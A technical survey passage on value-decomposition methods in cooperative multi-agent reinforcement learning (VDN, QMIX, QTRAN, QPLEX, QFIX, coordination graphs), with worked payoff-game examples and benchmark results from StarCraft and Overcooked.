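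With only four components, a planner with access to all the information can find a near-optimal policy. The study defines the price of decentralisation as the percentage by which a team's expected cost exceeds the planner's. It trains nine learning algorithms ten times each. Averaged over the decentralised algorithms, the price was 0.3% in the series system and 10.3% in the parallel one. The best decentralised method in the parallel system was IACC-PS, at 6.3%. It has no mixer, and its agents learn explicit policies with the help of a central value function.

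The following percentages, computed from the reported costs of each algorithm's best run, show how the two mixers compare:

| Components that must work | Planner's cost | VDN | QMIX | IACC-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | −0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 7.5% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 15.4% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

The small negative figure reflects sampling noise, since the cost estimates come from simulated runs. The pattern matches the one-step game. Where every component must work, an agent's reason to repair depends little on the others, and both mixers match the planner. As redundancy grows, each agent's best action depends more on what its teammates do, and VDN is the first to fall behind the planner. Bhustali and colleagues found the same trend with two and three components, no fixed charge and a smaller failure penalty.

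The one-step argument cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the planner pools all observations while each agent under VDN or QMIX knows only about its own component, and because learning adds errors. Shared information alone was not enough to coordinate the repairs. DCMAC, which gives every agent all the information but still has them choose their actions separately, lost 6.8% in the parallel system, whereas a central learner choosing joint actions lost under 1%. Private information also cannot explain why QMIX lost twice as much as IACC-PS, since IACC-PS acts on private information too.

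The true gaps between the decentralised methods and the optimum may be somewhat larger than these figures, because the planner reached its 48-hour limit before it could prove its policy optimal. For the parallel system, it proved only that the optimal cost is at least 43.67. The decentralised methods were still useful. In the parallel system, VDN's cost was 58.18, compared with 70.19 for a tuned rule for scheduling inspections and repairs.

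### How a misfit spoils an earlier choice

In a task with several steps, a wrong value can do harm even where the agents choose correctly. Rashid and colleagues show this with a two-step game. At the first step, agent 1 alone chooses which of two payoff tables the team plays next. In the safe table, every joint action pays 7. In the risky table, the payoffs are 0 for (A,A), 1 for (A,B) and (B,A), and 8 for (B,B). Agent 1 should choose the risky table, and the team should then play (B,B).

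The best additive fit to the risky table has values of −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Its maximum is at (B,B), so additive agents who reach this table play it perfectly. But the estimate for (B,B) is 6.5 instead of 8, and the training target for the first step uses this estimate, so the risky table is estimated to be worse than the safe one. After 5,000 episodes of uniformly random play, VDN's estimates were 6.51 for (B,B) and about 7 for the safe table. At the first step, its estimates for agent 1's two options were 6.94 for the safe table and 6.35 for the risky one. Greedy agents therefore choose the safe table and get a reward of 7.

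The IGM condition holds for Q_tot at every step of this game, and in both tables the agents' greedy actions are optimal for the real payoffs. The mistake at the first step comes from the size of a value, which the condition does not constrain. In the risky table, B is never worse than A for either agent, so a monotonic mixer can represent all four payoffs exactly and avoids the mistake.

Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce this failure in offline training, where the agents learn only from a fixed dataset. They balanced the dataset so that all possible patterns appeared equally often. VDN still undervalued the risky state and chose the safe payoff of 7, while a non-linear mixer found the payoff of 8. They describe the risky payoffs as non-monotonic, but in the original version of the game the payoffs are monotonic but not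 additive.

Their other experiments included a simulated control task with expert data, where values stayed bounded during training under VDN but grew exponentially under the more flexible non-linear mixer. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how errors build up over repeated updates. Each update moves Q_tot towards a target that itself contains a discounted Q_tot, so the error grows if the mixer amplifies errors in the utilities by more than the discount shrinks them. They restored stability by rescaling the values in each training batch, which leaves the solution of the learning equation unchanged. This problem cannot arise in single-step games like the 8/−12 game, because the target is just the payoff.

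### When a sum of local values is accurate

Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with tasks whose reward splits into one part for each agent, for example because each agent pursues its own goals within the team. The expected return then splits in the same way, but each part may still depend on every agent's situation, because one agent's actions can change what another encounters later. VDN replaces each part with a function of that agent's history alone, which the paper presents as an approximation.

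Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, work out when a sum of this type is exact. They consider agents with their own local states and rewards and take the team's policy as given. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that this policy takes two agents from one combination of states and actions to the next. The agents are separable if

P = x_1(M_1 ⊗ N_1) + … + x_K(M_K ⊗ N_K), with x_1 + … + x_K = 1.

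Each M_j is a transition matrix for agent 1 alone, and each N_j is one for agent 2 alone. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies the two agents' probabilities as if they moved independently. The coefficients x_j may be negative. If no such decomposition exists, the agents are entangled, a term Chen and Peng borrow from an analogous definition in quantum physics.

They prove that the joint value of separable agents is exactly the sum of their local values, and that each agent can learn its own part from local data. They also prove that if the joint value splits this way for every possible choice of local rewards, the agents must be separable. The condition has to cover every choice because the sum can be exact for particular rewards even when the agents are not separable. For example, if all rewards are zero, the sum is exact whatever the transitions.

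Separable agents need not be independent. Chen and Peng give the example of a ride-hailing service that assigns each order to one of two drivers at random. Exactly one driver works at a time, so their actions are linked, but the system is an even mixture of two independent systems and the sum is exact. If the service instead always sends the nearer driver, the first driver's chance of getting the next order depends on where the second one is, and the drivers are entangled. In a separable system, each agent's next state and action can depend only on its own current state and action.

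For entangled agents there is an error bound. Let E_i measure how far agent i's next state and action depend on the other agent, from 0 for no dependence up to 1, and let r_i be the largest size of agent i's reward. No joint value then differs from the sum of local values by more than

4γ(E_1 r_1 + E_2 r_2)/(1 − γ)².

The bound is loose when the discount factor is close to 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and E_i = 0.01 for both agents, it allows an error of 7.2, even though no value can exceed 20. Chen and Peng get a more encouraging result for index policies, which score each agent from its own state and activate the agents with the highest scores. For N agents, the error grows only in proportion to √N, so the error per agent shrinks as the team grows.

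The criterion concerns the accuracy of values under a fixed policy, and accurate values for the current policy do not guarantee that the agents will find a better one. It also assumes rewards that split between agents, which the payoffs of the 8/−12 game do not. But it can be too strict for VDN, which trains all the utilities together on the team's reward. Chen and Peng construct an entangled system in which functions that use both agents' rewards still add up to the exact joint value.

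## Models that cover every function meeting the condition

Additive and monotonic mixers satisfy the IGM condition by excluding many joint functions, including some that meet the condition, such as the payoff table of the 8/−12 game. QTRAN, QPLEX and QFIX are designed to remove that restriction while keeping the agents' choices consistent with the joint value. QTRAN uses penalties during training, while QPLEX and QFIX build the condition into the mixer. The evidence that representing more functions helps on larger tasks is mixed.

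### QTRAN: a sum that stays above the joint value

QTRAN is the method that Son and colleagues proposed when they named the condition. It trains a joint value network, Q_jt, which does not have to be a sum or a monotonic function of the utilities. The agents still need utilities whose greedy actions agree with Q_jt, and QTRAN finds them by comparing Q_jt with the plain sum of the utilities. Write ū for the agents' greedy actions taken together. The requirement is that

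Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n) + V(h) − Q_jt(h, a)

equals 0 when a = ū and is at least 0 for every other joint action. The correction term V(h) is the largest value of Q_jt at h minus the sum of the utilities at ū.

The sum, shifted by V, therefore has to touch Q_jt at the greedy joint action and must not drop below it anywhere else. This is enough to make ū a best joint action. For any other joint action a,

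Q_jt(ū) = (sum at ū) + V ≥ (sum at a) + V ≥ Q_jt(a).

The middle step holds because each agent's greedy action maximises its own term of the sum.

The sum can be very inaccurate away from ū. In the 8/−12 game, if both agents have utilities of 4, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, and V is 0, the sum is 8 at (A,A), 4 where exactly one agent plays A, and 0 elsewhere. It is 16 too high in the four penalty cells, but overestimates there carry no penalty. VDN would be penalized for the full error because it has to fit the payoffs, and its best fit ranks A last.

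The correction term V(h) matters when agents have private observations. Suppose each of two agents sees one coin, and the best achievable return is 8 if the coins match and 2 if they differ. Without V, the utilities of the agents' greedy actions would have to add up to 8 in each matching case and 2 in each mixed case. The two matching cases would then total 16 and the two mixed cases 4, which is impossible because both totals add the same four utilities. V(h) can make up the difference because it depends on both agents' histories. It does not depend on the actions, so it does not change how any agent ranks them. Son and colleagues show that V can be zero when every agent observes everything.

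Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- L_td = (Q_jt(h, a) − y)², the usual Q-learning error. The target y takes its next joint action from the agents' greedy choices.
- L_opt = (sum at ū + V − Q_jt(ū))², which pushes the two functions together at the greedy joint action.
- L_nopt = (min[sum at a + V − Q_jt(a), 0])², which charges the model only when the shifted sum falls below Q_jt at the joint action in the data.

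The algorithm holds Q_jt fixed in the last two losses, so the utilities adapt to the joint network. After training on the 8/−12 game, the joint network's estimates were within 0.02 of every payoff. The sum matched the joint network's estimate to two decimal places at (A,A) and exceeded it by between 0.05 and 18.14 in the other cells, as required.

With such a loose upper bound, the sum may be nearly as high for a terrible joint action as for the best one. Son and colleagues' second version, QTRAN-alt, tightens the bound. For each agent and each choice its teammates might make, the gap must be exactly zero for at least one of the agent's own actions. In a one-step game with 21 actions per agent, the original version gave most joint actions a sum close to the maximum, whereas QTRAN-alt separated good joint actions from bad ones much more clearly.

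### Why penalties only encourage the condition

VDN and QMIX satisfy the condition for Q_tot whatever their weights are. QTRAN satisfies it for Q_jt only if training drives L_opt and L_nopt to zero, which the network's structure does not guarantee.

The 8/−12 game shows how weakly the training losses can push agents to correct a wrong ranking. Suppose Q_jt has learned all nine payoffs, but both agents still rank B first. The shifted sum should equal 0 at (B,B) and be at least 8 at (A,A), which is impossible because the sum is largest at (B,B). If (A,A) makes up a share p of the data and both losses have weight 1, the smallest total loss possible with this ranking is 64p/(1 + p). That is 6.4 under uniformly random play. If the agents mostly play B and explore with ε = 0.1, they try (A,A) about once in 900 plays, and the loss from keeping the wrong ranking falls to 0.07.

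QTRAN also gives up some expressive power for speed. Its joint network shares layers with the utility networks and adds up their hidden features, a tradeoff Son and colleagues acknowledge.

QTRAN did well in its original small tests but poorly in harder ones. It performed worst of all the methods compared across the 17 StarCraft scenarios in *QPLEX* (2020). *QPLEX* suggests that ε-greedy data collection depends on sensible greedy actions, which soft constraints cannot guarantee. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *QFree* (2023), instead blame the difficulty of optimising three networks at once. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

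There is also a dispute about what QTRAN's requirement establishes. Son and colleagues say that it is both necessary and sufficient for IGM "under an affine transformation", meaning after multiplying each agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant. Their proof scales down any utilities that meet the IGM condition until their sum drops so little from its maximum that it stays above Q_jt.

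Baisero and colleagues object that this shows only that some such transformation works, whereas the IGM condition holds under all of them. For example, utilities of 10, 0 and 0 for both agents in the 8/−12 game meet the IGM condition, since both agents rank A first. V is then 8 − 20 = −12, so the shifted sum at (B,B) is −12, below the true payoff of 0. These utilities violate QTRAN's requirement and L_nopt penalises them, but dividing them by ten would make them meet it. In this game, utilities of the form c, 0, 0 meet the requirement only if c is between 0 and 4.

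The objection matters little for QTRAN as a training method, because shrinking the utilities does not change any agent's choice. But the requirement leaves out some combinations of utilities and joint functions that meet the IGM condition, so it cannot define an IGM-complete model.

### QPLEX: weighting each agent's shortfall

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, replace QTRAN's penalties with a mixer that cannot violate the condition. They split each utility into the agent's best value and an advantage, which is the shortfall from that best value:

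V_i = max Q_i and A_i = Q_i − V_i,

where the maximum is over agent i's own actions at its current history.

An advantage is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the action is greedy. The joint value splits in the same way into V_tot and A_tot. The IGM condition depends only on the advantages, because adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities does not change which action is best.

QPLEX first rescales each agent's values using information available only in training. It multiplies them by a positive weight and adds a bias, both of which may depend on the joint history. It then computes

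V_tot(h) = Σ V_i(h), A_tot(h, a) = Σ λ_i(h, a) A_i(h, a_i), Q_tot = V_tot + A_tot,

where every λ_i is positive. No term in the second sum can be above zero, and the sum is zero only if every agent's advantage is zero. The greedy joint actions are therefore exactly the maximisers of Q_tot, at every point in training.

QPLEX can represent more functions than an additive model because each weight λ_i can depend on the whole joint action. The same deviation by agent 1 can lower the joint value slightly when agent 2 plays A and sharply when agent 2 plays B. If every λ_i is 1, QPLEX reduces to an additive model with rescaled utilities, which Wang and colleagues identify with an earlier method called Qatten.

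In the *QPLEX* paper, the model's values came within about 0.2 of every payoff on uniformly sampled data from the 8/−12 game. The additive models learned almost exactly the best-fitting sum calculated earlier. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version that pays 6 at (B,B) and (C,C). QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX (which gives better joint actions more weight in a monotonic fit) still reached the payoff of 8, but VDN, QMIX and Qatten did not.

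QPLEX computes its λ weights with an attention module, a network component that learns how much importance to give each input. Replacing this module with a one-layer network gave similar results on StarCraft.

### A gap in QPLEX's stated conditions

Wang and colleagues derived QPLEX from conditions that they took to be equivalent to IGM. At every best joint action, the joint advantage and all the individual advantages must be zero. At every other joint action, the joint advantage must be negative and no individual advantage may be positive.

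Baisero and colleagues found a case that passes these conditions and still violates IGM. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both are indifferent, so all their individual advantages are zero. The joint advantage is

A(a_1, a_2) = −(a_1 − a_2)²,

which is 0 when the choices match and −1 when they differ. At (0,0) and (1,1) all the advantages are zero, as the conditions require. At (0,1) and (1,0) the joint advantage is negative and the individual ones are zero, which the conditions also allow. But either action is greedy for either agent, so all four joint actions are combinations of greedy actions, while only two of them are best. Agents that break ties at random would miscoordinate half the time.

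The missing requirement is that the joint advantage must be zero whenever all the individual advantages are zero. QPLEX still meets it because its joint advantage is a weighted sum of the individual advantages. The model therefore cannot produce the function in the counterexample, and the gap is only in the stated conditions.

The QFree conditions have a similar gap when agents are indifferent. They require only that the joint advantage be zero at the chosen greedy joint action and no higher elsewhere. In the example above, they would hold with (0,0) as the chosen action. QFree also returns to enforcing its conditions with a penalty in the loss.

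Wang and colleagues argue that a large enough QPLEX network can represent every function that meets the IGM condition. Baisero and colleagues accept this with a technical amendment. The theorem that Wang and colleagues cite covers only continuous functions, but the weights in their proof can be discontinuous. The proof therefore needs a weaker theorem that covers measurable functions, which leaves out only degenerate cases.

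### QFIX: the whole class in one formula

Baisero and colleagues circulated a simpler construction, QFIX, in 2025 and published the final version in 2026. They start from a corrected version of QPLEX's conditions: utilities and a joint function satisfy IGM exactly when the joint advantage is zero if and only if every individual advantage is zero. Any function with this property has the form

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) · f(A_1, …, A_n) + b(h).

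Here w is any positive function of the joint history and joint action, and b is any function of the joint history. The function f combines the individual advantages into a number that is never positive and is zero only when all of them are zero. The simplest choice of f is the sum of the individual advantages.

The first half of the proof starts with any w, f and b of this kind. If every agent plays a greedy action, all the advantages are zero, so f is zero and Q equals b. If at least one agent plays a non-greedy action, f is negative, and since w is positive, Q is less than b. The joint actions that maximise Q are therefore exactly the combinations of greedy actions, so the equality version of the condition holds.

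For the converse, take any utilities and joint function Q that satisfy the condition, and choose any allowed f. Set b(h) to the largest value of Q at h. When every agent is greedy, f is zero, the formula gives b, and the condition guarantees that Q equals b too. When some agent is not greedy, set

w(h, a) = (Q(h, a) − b(h)) / f(A_1, …, A_n).

The condition guarantees that this joint action is not optimal, so the numerator is negative. The denominator is also negative, so w is positive, as the formula requires. Substituting this w gives exactly Q(h, a). The formula therefore produces every function that satisfies the condition and no others, which is the definition of IGM-completeness.

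The 8/−12 game needs only a few numbers. Give each agent an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, let f be the sum, and set b = 8:

| Cells | Sum of advantages | w | w × sum + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | any positive number | 8 |
| One agent plays A (4 cells) | −1 | 20 | −12 |
| Neither plays A (4 cells) | −2 | 4 | 0 |

A deviation by one agent costs 20, and a deviation by both costs 8, which no sum or monotonic mixer can express.

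Training may not find this solution, even though the formula can represent the table. If both agents rank B first, the formula can still match seven of the nine payoffs exactly and give (A,A) and (B,B) values close to 4, for a total squared error of only about 32. Tao and colleagues found that training can leave QPLEX, which can represent the same class of functions, at suboptimal joint actions.

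### Turning the formula into a mixer

QFIX applies the formula to an existing model that satisfies IGM but cannot represent the whole class. It takes that model's joint advantage as f and trains two small networks to produce w and b. Baisero and colleagues built QFIX-sum from VDN and QFIX-mono from QMIX. A third version, QFIX-lin, gives each agent its own weight, which makes it more similar to QPLEX.

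They found that an additive form, Q+FIX, worked considerably better in practice:

Q = Q_base + w · A_base + b, with w > −1.

Q_base and A_base are the value and advantage of the original model. This form covers the same functions, since it only moves the starting point. When w = 0 and b = 0, it equals the original model, so the networks only have to learn a correction to that model.

The implementation also blocks the training signal from passing through the advantages in the correction, as QPLEX does. Baisero and colleagues say that why this helps is not fully understood. They suggest that a weight near −1 would otherwise cancel the part of the signal that distinguishes one action from another, while a very large weight would drown out the rest. With the signal blocked there, the agents' networks receive the signal that the original model would pass on for the same error, but the error comes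 from the corrected value.

### When tuned QMIX beat its successors

Evidence for the extra reach goes beyond payoff tables. *QPLEX* includes a game with two states and two agents in which only one pattern of coordinated actions earns a reward. With uniformly random data, the values learned by VDN, QMIX and Qatten grew without limit, whereas those learned by QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged to the optimum. When a model cannot fit its targets, its errors can carry over into the next targets. Yet flexibility does not always bring stability, since the more flexible mixer was the unstable one in Lee and colleagues' offline experiments, described earlier.

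QPLEX also beat the other methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where its median win rate, averaged over 17 scenarios, was at least ten percentage points higher than theirs. It was the best method on up to eight scenarios and fell behind on only two.

*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether such gains came from the mixers. Published comparisons contradicted each other, with QPLEX beating QMIX in its own paper but losing to it in another. The implementations also differed in details unrelated to mixing, such as the optimiser (the rule that updates the network's weights), the amount of past experience stored, the network width and the speed at which random exploration declined.

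Tuning these details for each scenario raised QMIX's win rate from 0% to 100% on a map where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, from 0% to 93% on one where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, and from 3% to 93% on one where the enemy has one extra unit.

To make the comparison fairer, they searched the same kind of settings for every method on two maps, then used one general configuration per method. The average below covers nine hard StarCraft maps and a predator-prey task. The last column gives the win rate on the map with one extra enemy, where the methods differed most.

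| Method | Restriction on the mixer | Average score | Map with one extra enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | sum | 91.2% | 43% |
| QMIX | monotonic | 94.9% | 75% |
| QPLEX | IGM only | 92.5% | 68% |
| Weighted QMIX | monotonic, with an unrestricted joint estimate | 90.5% | 56% |

The table supports the claim that looser constraints brought no gain on these tasks, which is weaker than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls as the monotonic constraint loosens. The gap between QMIX and QPLEX is 2.4 points, with five training runs per method on each task. VDN, the most restricted of the four methods, came behind both QMIX and QPLEX, so a tighter constraint is not always better either.

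Their ablation is more direct evidence that the constraint can help. They took two methods in which each agent has an explicit policy and a monotonic network only evaluates the team during training. These agents do not choose actions by maximising utilities, so they do not need the constraint. Removing it slowed learning on StarCraft, and for one method also on predator and prey.

### Why StarCraft suits monotonic mixing

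The reward in SMAC is close to a sum of individual contributions. The team earns points for the damage it deals, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. Hu and colleagues point out that one can credit each unit with its own damage, divide the points for a kill among the units nearby and give every unit a share of the points for winning. With the reward divided this way, a unit usually gains by hitting an enemy, whatever the other units do. In the 8/−12 game, by contrast, whether A is worth playing depends on what the partner plays.

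When a reward splits like this, a monotonic mixer loses little and has less to learn. Hu and colleagues argue that requiring non-negative weights halves the range of each weight, so training searches a much smaller space that still contains a good answer. Their argument is informal but fits their ablation.

The split is not exact. Suppose an enemy has 6 hit points left and two units can each deal 6 damage. If both fire at it, they waste one shot, so each unit should aim at the weak enemy only if the other aims elsewhere. A monotonic mixer cannot represent this preference, for the same reason it could not represent the repairs in the parallel system. Here, though, a mistake wastes one shot, and the units can choose again at the next step.

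By the same reasoning, a designer can change the reward instead of the mixer. In the payoff table whose highest payoff is 12, Hu and colleagues replaced the penalty of −12 with −0.5, which leaves (A,A) as the best joint action. QMIX then learned a value of 12.0 for (A,A) and −0.3 for every other cell, and its agents chose correctly. The model still could not reproduce the payoffs, but its best fit now had its maximum at (A,A), and training reached that fit. To use this method, the designer must know in advance which penalties are safe to shrink.

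### Newer tests of the extra reach

Work since 2021 gives more support to flexible mixers. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu and colleagues (a different group from the one that tuned QMIX) removed QMIX's monotonic constraint without replacing it. The resulting mixer can represent every function that meets the IGM condition, but it can also represent functions that violate it, so it is not IGM-complete. With mostly greedy exploration, it found the best joint action in the paper's payoff tables and outperformed monotonic baselines on larger benchmarks.

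Baisero and colleagues tested the three Q+FIX models on SMACv2, a revision of the StarCraft benchmark that draws unit types at random. They trained each model five times, for 10 million steps, on each of nine scenarios, which combined the game's three races with teams of 5, 10 and 20 units. The baselines came from a version of PyMARL2, the code library released with the 2021 tuning study. Both the baselines and the Q+FIX models used its already optimised settings, so the comparison is less open to the objection that the older methods were badly tuned.

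Q+FIX-sum clearly improved on VDN. QMIX often learned quickly at first and then levelled off at a lower return, while Q+FIX-mono usually kept the fast start and finished higher. QPLEX was strong in several scenarios but unstable in two, where its return dropped during training. Over all nine scenarios combined, the Q+FIX models were slightly ahead of QPLEX, even when the average left out the extreme runs.

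These results do not show that completeness itself is useful. The versions that Baisero and colleagues tested compute w and b from the true state, as is common in practice, instead of from the joint history. They still satisfy the IGM condition, but they can no longer represent every function that does, and the same is true of the QPLEX baseline. The experiments therefore only compare more restricted mixers with less restricted ones.

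The ranking also depends on the measure. Among the three baselines, QPLEX had the highest final return, followed by QMIX and then VDN, but QPLEX won the smallest share of battles, with VDN and QMIX about level. The training reward evidently does not correspond exactly to winning. The Q+FIX models matched or beat all three baselines overall on both measures.

Q+FIX uses small mixers to cover every function that meets the condition. The numbers below are mixer parameters, in thousands, for the Protoss scenarios, and exclude the agents' own networks. VDN's sum has no parameters.

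| Mixer | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38 | 83 | 201 |
| QPLEX | 135 | 326 | 882 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20 | 50 | 138 |
| Q+FIX-lin | 21 | 51 | 140 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54 | 180 | 743 |

Q+FIX-mono is larger than QMIX, so size could have explained its advantage. Baisero and colleagues checked this by enlarging QMIX to 166,000 parameters in the smallest Protoss scenario and shrinking Q+FIX-mono to 29,000, with similar changes elsewhere. The larger QMIX did no better than the original, and the smaller Q+FIX-mono did no worse. Wang and colleagues had also found that a QMIX as large as QPLEX still performed worse than QPLEX.

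The other benchmark was Overcooked, a game in which agents cooperate to prepare and deliver dishes. Baisero and colleagues trained each model 20 times on each of five kitchen layouts. They did not compare against QPLEX because the library they used did not include it. Every agent sees the full state, so computing w and b from the state is not a disadvantage here. The Q+FIX models matched or exceeded the average return of every baseline in all five layouts, with the largest gains in the two hardest. Q+FIX-mono was the strongest of the Q+FIX models.

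QMIX struggled in several of these layouts and sometimes did worse than VDN, although its monotonic mixer can represent every sum. Baisero and colleagues suggest that coordination helps in these kitchens but is not strictly required, since agents working fairly independently can still complete the dishes. They suggest that simpler methods may benefit from this.

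## Several equally good joint actions

The models in the previous section can represent every function that meets the IGM condition, but some very small payoff tables do not meet it with any set of utilities. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The best joint actions are (0,1) and (1,0).

Agents that choose separately can produce any combination of their greedy actions. If each agent has only one greedy action, they produce a single joint action, which leaves out one of the two best. If either agent is indifferent, the possible combinations include one with a reward of 0. No choice of utilities therefore satisfies the equality version of the condition. The counterexample that Baisero and colleagues raised against QPLEX's stated conditions is the same game with one agent's actions relabelled.

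The 8/−12 game has the same problem if (B,B) and (C,C) also pay 8. The three best joint actions then lie on the diagonal of the table, and no product of the agents' individual greedy sets equals that diagonal. Under uniform play, B and C each average −1.33 and A averages −5.33, so additive agents are indifferent between B and C. If each agent breaks the tie at random, they earn 8 half the time and 0 otherwise.

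### What it costs to commit to one optimum

In the differing-actions game every row and every column averages 0.5, so the best additive fit under uniform play is 0.5 in all four cells. Both agents are indifferent, and random tie-breaking fails half the time. More flexible models can do better:

| Fit | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
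| Best sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Monotonic, agents favour different actions | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Monotonic, both agents favour 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| IGM-complete, agents favour different actions | 1 | 1 − η | 0 | 0 | η² |

On uniform data, the two monotonic fits have the same error, so minimizing error does not favor the fit under which greedy agents earn 1 over the fit under which they earn 0. An IGM-complete model can make η arbitrarily small but never zero.

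*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that satisfies the equality can represent this table exactly. In its experiments, none of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX reached zero error when trained on uniform data.

The subset version only requires the team to settle on one optimal joint action. If agent 1 has utilities 1 and 0 for actions 0 and 1, and agent 2 has utilities 0 and 1, greedy agents choose (0,1) and earn the full reward.

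The model undervalues the optimum that the agents do not choose. A sum that is exact at (0,1), (0,0) and (1,1) must give (1,0) a value of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, when its true payoff is 1. A monotonic mixer that is exact in those three cells can give it at most 0. Fitting the model to play near the chosen optimum has the same effect. If the agents favour (0,1) and explore with ε = 0.1, the best additive fit is 0.995 at (0,1), 0.095 where the actions match and −0.805 at (1,0). Its summed squared error over the four cells is about 3.3, more than three times that of the uniform fit, but its greedy agents are now optimal.

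Fu and colleagues saw this pattern when they repeated their experiment with ε-greedy data. All three methods learned a value near 1 for one of the two optima. The errors of VDN and QMIX grew during training, while QPLEX's shrank without reaching zero. Fu and colleagues write in the main text that value decomposition methods "fundamentally fail to converge" in this game. That is too strong given this result, because the methods can still learn to play the game even though they fail to represent its payoff table.

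Whether the undervalued optimum matters depends on how the team will be used. It doesn't distort training targets at earlier steps much, because the value of the best joint action is nearly right. But it can matter when agents from different training runs are paired. If one run settles on (0,1) and another on (1,0), agent 1 from the first run and agent 2 from the second both play 0 and earn nothing. Fu and colleagues mention adapting to new situations and working with people as reasons to learn several optima.

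### The permutation game and shared parameters

Fu and colleagues extend the game to n agents with n actions each, and give a reward of 1 only if all the agents choose different actions. They call it the permutation game. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward.

When agents must choose different actions, the common shortcut of giving them all the same network causes more trouble than the IGM condition. If two agents choose independently between actions 0 and 1 using a shared policy that plays 0 with probability α, their actions differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. With n agents and n actions, the probability that all the agents choose different actions is at most n!/nⁿ, or 9.4% for four agents. Greedy agents with identical utilities and inputs do even worse, because they always choose the same action unless several actions tie for the highest utility.

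Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods can learn an optimum when the agents have separate policies. These methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions to raise the expected return. If p and q are the two agents' probabilities of playing 0, the expected payoff is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Its derivative is 1 − 2q with respect to p and 1 − 2p with respect to q. Under gradient ascent on these probabilities, the gap p − q grows at a rate of twice its size, so any initial difference widens until one agent always plays 0 and the other always plays 1. If the agents share parameters, the gap starts at zero and stays there, and both probabilities move to 0.5.

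Adding a label that identifies each agent to its input can be enough for agents to settle on one of several equally good joint actions. In Fu and colleagues' Bridge task, two agents start at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and must swap places, so one has to wait. The best possible reward is −0.48. Over three runs, policy gradient agents with labels or separate networks reached it. Those sharing one policy without labels averaged −0.64, while QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48.

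Fu and colleagues attribute the failures of QMIX and QPLEX to limits on what these methods can represent, but the task may not isolate that cause. The observations look the same from both ends of the bridge, and the paper describes sharing a utility network among agents as the usual practice. If these agents shared a network and had no labels to tell them apart, the network would initially favor the same move for both, whichever mixer was used.

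Labels also helped on the StarCraft map where five Marines face six, raising the median win rate of a shared policy from 35% to 89%. Separate networks reached only 44%, possibly because each learns from less data.

### Choosing in turn

In Fu and colleagues' sequential policies, agents act in order and each one takes account of the actions already chosen, so it can avoid duplicating them. In the permutation game, each agent can pick uniformly at random from the actions not yet taken, which produces all n! best joint actions equally often.

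When n agents must each choose a different one of n actions, separate policies cannot vary among the optimal joint actions without losing reward. If they always succeed, no two agents can ever use the same action, even on different attempts. Each agent therefore has only one action, and the team always plays the same joint action. In an experiment with four agents, sequential policies found all 24 optima, while separate policies settled on one.

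The drawback is the communication that Amato pointed out. The earlier choices have to arrive reliably within the same time step, and the delay grows with the size of the team. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their multi-optimum training converges more slowly, particularly with many agents.

The gain in reward is uncertain because a team needs only one optimum to earn the maximum. Fu and colleagues added sequential choice to HAPPO, a method that updates separate policies one after another, and tested it on six football scenarios. The median win rate rose in three and fell in three. The largest rise, from 54% to 61%, and the largest fall, from 29% to 17%, were small compared with the spread between runs, about 40 percentage points.

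### Pairwise value terms

Another approach is to put the dependence between actions into the value function. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, add a payoff function for each connected pair of agents to the sum of utilities. Leaving out scaling constants,

Q_tot = Σ f_i(a_i) + Σ f_ij(a_i, a_j).

In the differing-actions game, the single pair's function can be the payoff table itself, so both optima keep their value of 1.

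The agents can no longer choose by looking only at their own utilities, so they exchange messages. For each action a neighbour might take, an agent sends that neighbour the best total its own side of the graph could then reach. After several rounds, each agent adds the messages it has received to its own utilities and picks the action with the highest result.

Exact ties can still cause failures. In the differing-actions game, each agent's message shows a payoff of 1 for either action the other takes, so both remain indifferent. A tiny preference is enough to coordinate them. If agent 1's utility for action 0 is 0.01, its message gives agent 2 a total of 1 for playing 0 and 1.01 for playing 1, so agent 2 plays 1 and agent 1 plays 0. Trained networks rarely produce exact ties, so they usually have small differences like this.

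For n agents with m actions each, E connected pairs and k rounds, the search takes on the order of k·m·(n + m)·E steps. With eight agents and six actions each, eight rounds on a fully connected graph take about 19,000 steps, whereas there are about 1.7 million joint actions. Either the agents communicate in every round or a central controller does the calculation. The messages are guaranteed to converge to the right answer only if the graph has no loops, and a fully connected graph with three or more agents always has loops. Böhmer and colleagues note that normalising the messages often makes them converge anyway.

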